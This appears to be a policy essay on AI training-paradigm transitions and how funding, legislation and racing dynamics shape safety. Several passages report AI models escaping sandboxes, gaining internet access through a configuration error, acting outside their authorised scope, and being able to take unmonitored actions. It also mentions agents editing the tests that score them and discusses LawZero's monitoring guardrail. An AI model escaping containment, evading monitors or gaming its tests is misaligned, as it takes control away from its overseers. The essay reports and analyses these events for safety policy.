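Governments also spend much more on defending against AI than on changing how developers build it. The British plan described in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) gives four security programmes about 15 times as much as the Alignment Project's first round. One of the four is a £70 million centre for finding software vulnerabilities. Such programmes may protect people well whichever training method developers use, but they do little to influence which method developers choose.

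### What can a small grant buy?

The Alignment Project offers researchers up to £1 million (about $1.3 million) each. The maximum grant would buy between 670 and 6,700 agent training tasks at the prices developers pay, or four runs like R1's. Rajan's audit of coding environments used only $87 of language model calls, so a funder who wanted many more audits would mostly pay for people's time.

Test sets and shared tools are good value because every developer can use what one group builds. They also let an outsider influence a company without matching its budget. But developers still have to want the tool. OpenAI released free labels for individual reasoning steps, and developers still rewarded models for their final answers.

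Training researchers may be a better investment when nobody knows which method will come next. LawZero, for example, supervises new researchers through MATS, a training programme for AI safety. According to MATS's *LawZero*, trainees can work on parts of LawZero's own system or study how language models recognise their own situation. A trainee who learns to estimate a model's uncertainty can use much of that skill on a different kind of model, or take it to a frontier company.

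### The Alignment Project

AISI announced the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million in funding (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By the following February, the fund had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its other supporters include Microsoft, Amazon, several governments and CIFAR, which paid for the Canadian neural network programme. The first awards went to 60 projects in eight countries (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The average is about £450,000 a project.

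The fund spreads its money across many subjects, including economics, cryptography and cognitive science, which makes sense if the main method might change. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI as saying it contributed partly to support research that would still matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". OpenAI also said its money would not influence which projects AISI selects. Even so, a fund that depends on frontier developers for a fifth or more of its budget may find it awkward to support work that would make their main product less attractive.

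The fund's timing is a more serious limitation. Nearly seven months passed between the announcement and the first awards. If AISI had announced the fund on the day OpenAI released o1-preview, researchers would have received grants in early April 2025. Most developers had probably settled on rewarding final answers by the end of that spring, so the researchers would have had only a few weeks to produce persuasive results. Seven months is quick for a new government programme, and later rounds can be quicker because staff and reviewers are already in place. But a funder who waits for a transition before setting up a programme will probably be too late to influence it.

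### LawZero and Scientist AI

LawZero is trying to replace the current approach, at least for some uses. Bengio argues that developers create unnecessary danger by training AI systems to act. A model that imitates people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for the effects of its outputs. In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* (2025), Bengio proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without goals. It could check the actions of AI agents, help with scientific research, and eventually help people design more powerful systems safely.

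*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. First, software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. "The earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote, on this date, that the earth is flat". Only things like measurements, proofs and program outputs count as observed facts. The model then learns to explain why people made their claims, and one possible explanation is always that the claim is true. A user can then ask whether the earth is flat and get a probability, whereas an ordinary language model might repeat what people tend to say.

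Second, training compares the model's predictions only with a fixed set of data. Developers never reward or select a version of the model based on what happened when people used its predictions. This rules out the usual agent training, in which the reward depends on whether the agent's actions worked. So Scientist AI is a real alternative to the current paradigm, and its safety tax could be large if agent training remains the best way to make models more capable.

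Third, ordinary code uses the model's predictions to allow or block each answer or action. It first obtains the model's estimates of how likely a specified harm is if the system goes ahead and if it does nothing. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent if the system does nothing and 2 per cent if it acts. The natural logarithm of the odds rises from about −6.9 to −3.9, an increase of 3. If the developer has limited the increase to 2, the code blocks the action.

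The paper also tries to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To help bring about a complicated disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger consistently across many questions. Few possible predictors do that by chance, and training gives no reward for it. The main result is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any one level of training error before training begins, and C is the factor by which training can increase that share. As an invented example, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that R and C are small without measuring them in a working system, so a critic could accept the proof and still doubt the conclusion.

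Bengio and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They list what the data-rewriting software must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. Their guarantee doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor, mistakes from too little data, or the safety of an agent built around the predictor. They also accept that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, although they think such beliefs would have to distort many predictions before becoming dangerous.

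LawZero's experiments are less advanced than its theory. In one study described in LawZero's *Research*, open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify, often perfectly, which sentence researchers had disturbed in the models' internal activity. This might one day help to show whether a model can detect that it is in training, but it doesn't test whether Scientist AI works. In July 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero's staff of about 40 had not yet decided what their final product would be. Their immediate aim was to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

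A guardrail is easier to sell than a new kind of AI, but it supplements agent training and doesn't replace it. Bengio told reporters that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*), so it may need support for as long as agents keep improving. LawZero plans to start from open models, which can save money, but those models may be less capable than the agents it wants to check.

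### Did LawZero's early money pay off?

LawZero's initial funding helped it raise more money. *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) reports that the first donors included the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. Their money was enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Canada signed a letter of intent after eight months, as reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026). Seven months after that, Canada offered C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The two offers total about seven times the original sum and came shortly before the original money was due to run out.

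At the launch, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first and then ask governments or companies to pay for it at full scale. The governments committed before anyone had demonstrated it near that scale. In LawZero's announcement (2026), the German minister praises the mathematical approach, but he and the Canadian ministers also mention technological sovereignty and good jobs. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero will open a Berlin office and buy computing from Canadian data centre companies. A less famous founder with the same idea, or one who planned to spend the money elsewhere, might not have received as much support.

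The money also came late for the transition to agents. LawZero opened while developers were still adopting agent training, but most large developers had probably settled on it by the time of Canada's letter of intent in February 2026. The new funding is therefore more likely to influence what comes after agent training than agent training itself.

### How a law can fix one paradigm in its definitions

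Legislators who want to regulate frontier AI have to define which models or companies they mean. While pretraining was the main way to improve models, training compute was a convenient measure because it rose with capability and a developer could calculate it before anyone had tested the model. But if a new paradigm lets developers get much more capability from the same compute, a model just below a compute threshold may be more dangerous than the models legislators had in mind.

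The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The threshold applies to the cumulative computing used for training, and an explanatory passage gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Reinforcement learning probably counts too, although the passage doesn't list it.

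California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts more kinds of computing toward it, expressly including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to a model. Any developer above the threshold has to publish information about its new models, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a full safety framework. Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue test.

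Other definitions can also become outdated. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model mentions "self-supervision at scale" (learning from raw data, as in pretraining), though only as an example. California's definition requires training on a "broad data set". That describes today's models well, but lawyers might argue about whether it covers a future agent that had learned mostly by practising in simulated workplaces.

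### A model with modest pretraining and heavy reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so pretraining takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.

The developer then trains the model with reinforcement learning. The model makes 60 million attempts at various tasks, writing 100,000 tokens in each. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes another six. The attempts therefore add 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations for writing and 3.6 × 10²⁴ for learning. A second developer starts with the same pretrained model but has it make 1.2 billion attempts. The table gives the totals in units of 10²⁵ operations, so the EU threshold is 1 and California's is 10.

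| Model | Pretraining only | Pretraining and learning from attempts | Everything, including writing the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million attempts | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 1.2 billion attempts | 0.60 | 7.80 | 10.20 |

If regulators counted only pretraining, both models would fall below the thresholds in both laws, although the second developer used 16 times as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Under the most inclusive count, the first model is above the EU threshold and the second is above both. The first model exceeds the EU threshold, and the second exceeds California's, only if the computing used to write attempts counts. California's SB 53 probably includes it, since writing attempts is part of reinforcement learning. The EU's mention of synthetic data suggests that it counts there too.

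The broader wording of California's SB 53 matters less than its higher threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly all of them for reinforcement learning, could fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under SB 53.

A revenue test doesn't distinguish between the two models. If both developers earn $2 billion a year, both exceed the $500 million threshold, however they train their models. If the second earns only $100 million, it avoids the heaviest duties in SB 53 despite using far more computing. Revenue is also a poor measure of new companies such as AMI, which probably had very little revenue when it raised its first $1 billion. A test based on research spending would cover such a company sooner.

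Neither computing threshold counts what a model uses to answer customers. This omission matters for reasoning models, which do better when they use more computing per answer. A model distilled from a stronger one may also stay below the thresholds, because the computing used to train the stronger model probably doesn't count toward the distilled model's total.

### Legislation and the pace of method change

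The table sets the main dates of the two laws beside the methods of the time.

| Date | Legislation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | Developers concentrate on pretraining |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree rules for general-purpose models | RLHF is standard after pretraining |
| August–September 2024 | AI Act enters into force; California's governor vetoes SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53 | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
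| January 2025 | A California senator introduces SB 53 | DeepSeek publishes R1 |
| August 2025 | EU rules for general-purpose models begin to apply | Demand for agent training grows |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Agent training is close to standard |
| August 2026 | Commission gains the power to fine developers of general-purpose models | Agent training is standard |

The EU took five years and three months to go from proposing the AI Act to being able to fine developers of general-purpose models. The original proposal had no separate rules for these models, but even counting from the agreement that added them, it took 32 months. OpenAI released its first reasoning model only six weeks after the Act came into force.

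SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, partly because legislators had already spent most of 2024 debating SB 1047. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, the process took 23 months. After o1-preview, developers took about eight months to settle on rewarding results and about 17 to make large-scale agent training standard. A state that began with a well-prepared bill could therefore have a law in force while agent training was still spreading, as California did. But SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents, and it doesn't require any particular way of training or scoring agents.

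### Keeping thresholds up to date

Legislators can make a law easier to update than it was to pass. The EU lets the Commission change the computing threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on criteria such as its test results, the tools it can use and its number of business users. The second power is more useful in a transition because the Commission can respond to one surprising model without first working out a new formula for all models.

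California chose a slower method. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature must pass them. This gives developers more certainty and keeps elected politicians in charge, but an outdated definition could last for at least another legislative session.

A legislature could instead link the threshold to the largest training runs, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used in the largest known run. That would spare small developers as computing got cheaper. But it would also exempt models that had been covered the year before and were no less dangerous, and it would still fail if computing stopped being a good guide to capability.

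Combining several criteria is probably safest. A regulator could use computing or research spending to decide which developers must report, then use the reports and tests of the models to decide which developers need to do more. The first criterion does not need to be very accurate if reporting costs little.

### The case against rules that name a technique

Writing a technique into law is riskiest when people have just begun to understand it. In 2025, a legislature might reasonably have banned all training on the chain of thought to keep it faithful to the model's reasoning. That ban would have ruled out Anwar and colleagues' method of making the chain of thought more informative. If a rule names a technique, developers may also move the same activity to a stage of training that the rule doesn't mention.

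Rules about results avoid some of this. A regulator could set a minimum level of measured monitorability and let developers decide how to reach it. But developers might learn to do well on the test without making their systems easier to oversee, and regulators would need experts who could tell the difference. Technical rules are sometimes easier to check. For example, an inspector can examine whether an agent was able to edit the tests that scored it, a check that would still make sense under any method that rewards agents automatically.

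A rule's strictness also matters. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that a minimum safety level increases investment in safety, whether it applies to the company that provides a model or to the businesses that use it. If the minimum is very strict, however, the provider may leave the market. The paper also discusses an earlier model in which a weak rule reduces investment, and attributes that result to the earlier model's simpler assumptions about costs. Neither result is much evidence about the most serious risks, because the paper covers ordinary failures such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

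### Which lever suits which stage?

Funding is most useful at the earliest stage, when few people are working on a method and nobody is sure it will succeed. RLHF and the Canadian neural network programme are evidence that early funding can make a method arrive sooner, but weaker evidence that it can determine which method prevails. LawZero is a more direct test of whether funding can change the direction of research, but it hasn't yet shown that its approach is workable.

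Once a new method has succeeded in public, only funders who already have money, staff and contacts are likely to act in time. They could keep part of their budget for grants that take days to approve, and spend it on tools and tests that fit the new method. Voluntary agreements between developers can also start quickly at this stage. The evidence about timing is fairly good, because we know when the main models appeared and how long the Alignment Project took, but we have much less evidence that faster grants would have changed what developers did.

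Regulation is more useful after developers have found a workable safeguard but before all of them have adopted it. It can then keep companies that skip the safeguard from undercutting those that use it. It can also keep a safeguard in place after a temporary subsidy ends, which matters for safeguards, such as sealed tests, that don't make a product more attractive. This argument rests mainly on economic theory. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there has hardly been time to see whether the threat of fines changes how they train models.

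Even before that stage, legislators could require large developers to report which parts of training used the most computing, what the training rewarded, and how much of a model's reasoning people can read. Developers could answer these questions under any paradigm so far, and regulators would learn about a change of method from the companies making it.

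## Do transitions open room for steering or intensify racing?

Grants, norms and laws have to influence competing companies, and there is a good argument that a new training method makes those companies race harder. Nobody has much of a head start with a new method, so a company that had fallen behind can catch up. The leader can't be sure that it still leads, and has less time to spare for safety tests or a slower design. It also has more reason to keep its discoveries secret, because a rival may lack only one good idea. That secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing which defaults it is choosing. New companies enter while early progress is still inexpensive, so any norm has to cover more parties.

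There is also a good argument that a transition makes developers easier to influence. A company that has just begun agent training hasn't paid for thousands of RL environments or written the software to run them. Its researchers are choosing their next projects, so an interesting safety problem or a free tool may attract them. No product depends on how the company scores its agents, so it can change the scoring without disappointing customers.

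Both arguments can be right because developers have little work to discard if they switch designs during a transition, but falling behind while they switch may do them unusual harm. A company might need only a week to rebuild its scoring software early in a transition, compared with a year later on, yet still refuse to spend the week if five rivals are about to release similar models. A safeguard that takes almost no time should therefore be easiest to introduce during a transition, while one that slows training may be hardest to introduce then.

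### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal argument about racing, a short model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and only the first one matters. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

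A team can therefore make up for a lack of skill by taking more risk. µ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. If µ is large, teams differ so much in skill that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

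Suppose there are four teams, e is 0.5 and µ is 1. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all four choose the same level of safety and each has a one-in-four chance of winning. Suppose that level is 0.8 and one team cuts its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of a rival is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so the team gains 0.004 on average. It also loses 0.0025 on average, because the cut adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the quarter of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so every team makes the cut. They keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain has also fallen to 0.0025 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. For n teams, the level of safety is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

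If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), which is x/2.5 here. On average, the most capable of the four teams has a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.32, so the chance of disaster is 68 per cent.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The runner-up can narrowly win by choosing 0.3, which is worth 0.3 to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so it will take the risk. The leader can prevent this by cutting its safety level to 0.4, because both options are then worth 0.2 to the runner-up. Averaged over all possible margins, the chance of disaster is 61 per cent.

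The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| Six teams | 67% | 76% | 72% |
| Enmity doubles (e = 1) | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Skill matters half as much (µ = 0.5) | 75% | 84% | 80% |
| Skill matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 36% | 39% |

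These percentages show which changes matter, but they aren't estimates of real danger. More enmity always increases the risk, and more teams usually do. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

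The race is also more dangerous when teams know where they stand. In every row, the danger is lowest when they don't know, because a team that can't tell whether it is behind has no special reason to gamble.

### What a transition changes in the model

A transition probably increases the number of competing teams. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies were still spending so little on reinforcement learning for reasoning that an increase from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He added, in a passage that BGR quotes, that several companies could build good reasoning models for the time being if they started from a strong pretrained model. He expected this to end soon, as everyone spent more.

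A transition also changes what the teams know, which at first lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues noted that people can know their own resources quite well without knowing which route leads to powerful AI, and so not know their real capability. A company starting on an untested method is in much this position. Suppose four established developers know each other's capabilities before the transition, for a risk of 61 per cent. If one company joins and nobody knows where they stand with the new method, the risk is 60 per cent. If two join, it is 67 per cent, rising to 72 per cent once everyone learns from published results who is ahead. In this example, the risk is therefore highest after the new companies have joined and the first impressive results are public.

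The effect on µ is harder to predict. If followers can copy the new method easily, capabilities move closer together and the risk rises. If success depends on rare expertise, the leader may be far enough ahead to be careful. A new method doesn't change enmity by itself, but a successful entrant from a rival country might.

The same model also supports steering. Armstrong and colleagues thought that technology largely determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking (µ), but they suggested directing research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks. In the example where every team knows everyone's capability, doubling µ cuts the risk of disaster from 61 to 39 per cent, while halving the number of teams cuts it only to 42 per cent. If a transition offers a choice between two methods, and cutting corners helps much less with one of them, influencing that choice could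 reduce the risk more than persuading half the companies to leave the race.

The model probably exaggerates the conflict between speed and safety. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that teams may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. For example, developers already have commercial reasons to want protection against cheating in RL environments. The model also describes a single race with one finish, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and can learn from a minor accident.

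### How companies, markets and governments reacted to R1

DeepSeek's publication of R1 in January 2025 is the clearest case of a follower catching up during a transition. Within days, investors drove down the share price of the chip maker Nvidia, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Bank of America analysts objected that the widely quoted training cost of $5.58 million left out research, experiments and data.

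Amodei also tried to calm the reaction. Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"* quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older. He wrote that DeepSeek had spent a good deal less, but nowhere near as little as people claimed. Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO* points out that Anthropic had no reasoning model of its own at the time, so he had some interest in playing R1 down. Even so, he described companies working very quickly to raise their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. That is reasonably good evidence that the transition intensified competition, although some of this spending would have happened without R1.

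Governments and their advisers also treated DeepSeek's model as a move in a contest between countries. Amodei used the occasion to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the chip shortage had pushed Chinese companies to train more efficiently. In February, Xi Jinping met Chinese technology executives, including DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder told Xi there that recent breakthroughs by Huawei and its partners had made him less worried about American controls. In the terms of the racing model, this suggests that enmity was rising, though it doesn't amount to a government race to build the most powerful AI.

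It is much harder to tell whether developers cut their safety testing because of R1. Share prices and spending plans are public, but companies seldom publish how many weeks they test a model or how many they had planned to test it. A release may also come early because the model was ready. R1 is therefore good evidence of more competitors and more spending, but not of the lower safety that the race model predicts.

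DeepSeek's release of R1 shows that races don't always reward secrecy. OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden, but DeepSeek was behind and had much to gain from attention, so it released R1 openly. The release did more than any other episode to intensify the race, but it may also have made readable reasoning a more common default, which is useful, because models trained on R1's output probably picked it up.

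### Is racing in anyone's interest?

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is rational, even for a selfish country. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. People who favour racing usually assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who gets it first, and that rivals are already racing. They often add that slowing down would also delay safety work, because safety researchers need advanced models to study.

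Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs that favour racing and revise them in three steps. Each number is what one country gets.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Count the dangers of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Count the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

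The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

The first revision is to count dangers that the winner would share. Even if AI did what its designers intended, a small group could misuse it, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence by finding hidden missile submarines. Racing hurts safety research as well. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. And testing a model for danger does little good if the company or country can't risk stopping if it finds any.

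The second revision lowers the value of winning. A slight lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and a rival could narrow it by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre. R1 supports this doubt, since Amodei estimated that DeepSeek was less than a year behind.

The argument depends on the last revision. In the third row, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so any suspicion that the rival will race is a reason to race. Only the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and enforceable agreements, make holding back the better choice against a rival that does the same. The result is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it trusts the other to do so. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to race. At 50 per cent, holding back is worth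 2.5 and racing is worth 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the two-thirds threshold is only illustrative.

Critics can reply that rivals are already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, but in 2025 they thought no such race was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers moved between countries, and companies gave many models away. They worried that one country's decision to race would convince the others that they had to race too. Their argument is about governments, and it is less reassuring about companies, which have been competing openly for years.

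They also considered deterrence, in which countries threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. They were unsure whether to recommend it, since a mistaken attack on a data centre could escalate towards nuclear war.

A paradigm transition worsens the trust problem in one respect, because an agreement to slow down may be hardest to verify early in the transition, before the new method needs large amounts of computing power. Inspectors can watch large data centres fairly easily, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that more efficient algorithms could make advanced AI harder to monitor. When an extra million dollars buys huge gains, as Amodei described in January 2025, a country could break the agreement by running a project too small for inspectors to notice.

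### The restraint of 2026

In 2026, leading companies and their staff began to support slowing down, at least in principle. On 28 July, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the ability to slow down if that became necessary, but weren't asking for a slowdown now.

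Employees of frontier AI labs wrote in an open letter that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (full text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped word it (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). By one rough count, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind division.

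Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, thought the letter understated the danger. He objected in particular to its mention of security measures, which he considers futile against AI that can rapidly improve itself. Mowshowitz agreed that some of the wording was too soft, but thought a blunter letter would have attracted fewer important signatories.

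Companies also stopped some of their own work. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

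OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October.

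The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October the outside safety evaluators Redwood Research and METR disclosed further weaknesses, which they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

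In September, Amodei proposed a more lasting arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with independent evaluators working inside AI companies, the industry coordinating its pace, and governments cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators inside a company could confirm that it was taking precautions without revealing its progress to rivals. This could build trust while avoiding the danger that, in the race model, comes from teams knowing each other's capabilities.

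OpenAI then shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could ignore it at little legal risk.

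### Did the transition or the security incidents cause the restraint?

The security incidents were clearly the immediate cause of OpenAI's pauses, which began after models escaped and ended once the company had made repairs. OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to stop too, which is hard to explain if every company has to race whatever happens. But each pause was short, and OpenAI may simply have been following its own interests, since preventing another escape protected its customers and its reputation.

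6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) links the letter to the OpenAI incident, and one signatory from OpenAI wrote that recent events showed that alignment needed more resources than people had thought. The letter's text, however, is about the possibility that AI systems will soon automate AI research. That would arguably be another paradigm transition, since developers would rely mainly on AI systems to improve their models.

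Many people were worried about this before the incidents. Anthropic traced its support for the 2026 letter to its own research on self-improving AI, published in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, online by 10 June, Amodei complained that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people had signed an earlier open letter in favour of a moratorium on superintelligence by November 2025. The incidents probably made the 2026 letter more urgent and easier to sign.

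Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people may react to the expected arrival of very advanced AI before it exists, and that their reaction can change what happens. He compares this to a bank run, where customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. In AI, however, the same expectation can have opposite effects. Someone who expects AI to automate research soon may want an agreement to slow down, or may want to be the first to automate it.

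The transition to agents also helped cause the incidents, since a model without tools can't break into another company's computers. But most large developers had probably settled on agent training by February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. The restraint therefore came from experience with a method that was already standard, not from companies still being open to other methods.

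Most of that restraint slowed AI without steering it, since OpenAI resumed the same kind of training. A few changes could last, such as blocking internet access during training and letting evaluators work inside the company. They may become defaults for training agents if other developers copy them. A company that has rebuilt its systems around these changes also has little reason to reverse them. But an 11-day pause is very little evidence of whether a company would accept a safeguard that put it months behind its rivals.

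## How could a transition be recognized in time?

A funder or regulator that wants to use a paradigm transition has to notice it while developers are still choosing their defaults. With reasoning models, this period lasted about eight months after o1-preview came out in September 2024, only slightly longer than the Alignment Project took to award its first grants.

Several signs might appear sooner. Test scores may start to rise faster. Developers may divide their computing power differently or buy new kinds of training data. Papers on a subject may multiply, while a company that used to publish on it stops. Researchers may leave to found companies, and rivals may quickly replicate a surprising result.

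### Breaks in capability trends

Test scores are hard to compare over several years because old tests become too easy and new ones replace them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty together. If two models were scored on different tests, a third model scored on both tests can link them. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

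Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit bends on 8 April 2024, when progress speeds up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Two lines beat one in 80 to 90 per cent of resamples, depending on how heavily the extra line is penalised. That is fairly good evidence of an acceleration, but its date is much less certain. The 90 per cent interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before o1-preview.

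The early date may come from the method. Because the two lines have to meet, a sudden jump in scores moves the bend to an earlier date. In later figures from Epoch AI, the best score rises by 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and by 14 for reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released on the same day as o1-preview in September 2024, scored about 4 points above the best non-reasoning model of that month. If we extend the steeper line backwards from o1-mini, the gap shrinks by 8 points a year and closes in March 2024, so the jump in September could look like a bend that spring.

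But something may really have changed in early 2024. In the same figures, the best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points in the year to February 2024 and by 11 in the following year. Some commenters on the forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suspected that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning with automatic checks to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering.

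The post is about METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. It refits the trend repeatedly, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The estimated date of the break ranged between January 2023 and May 2024.

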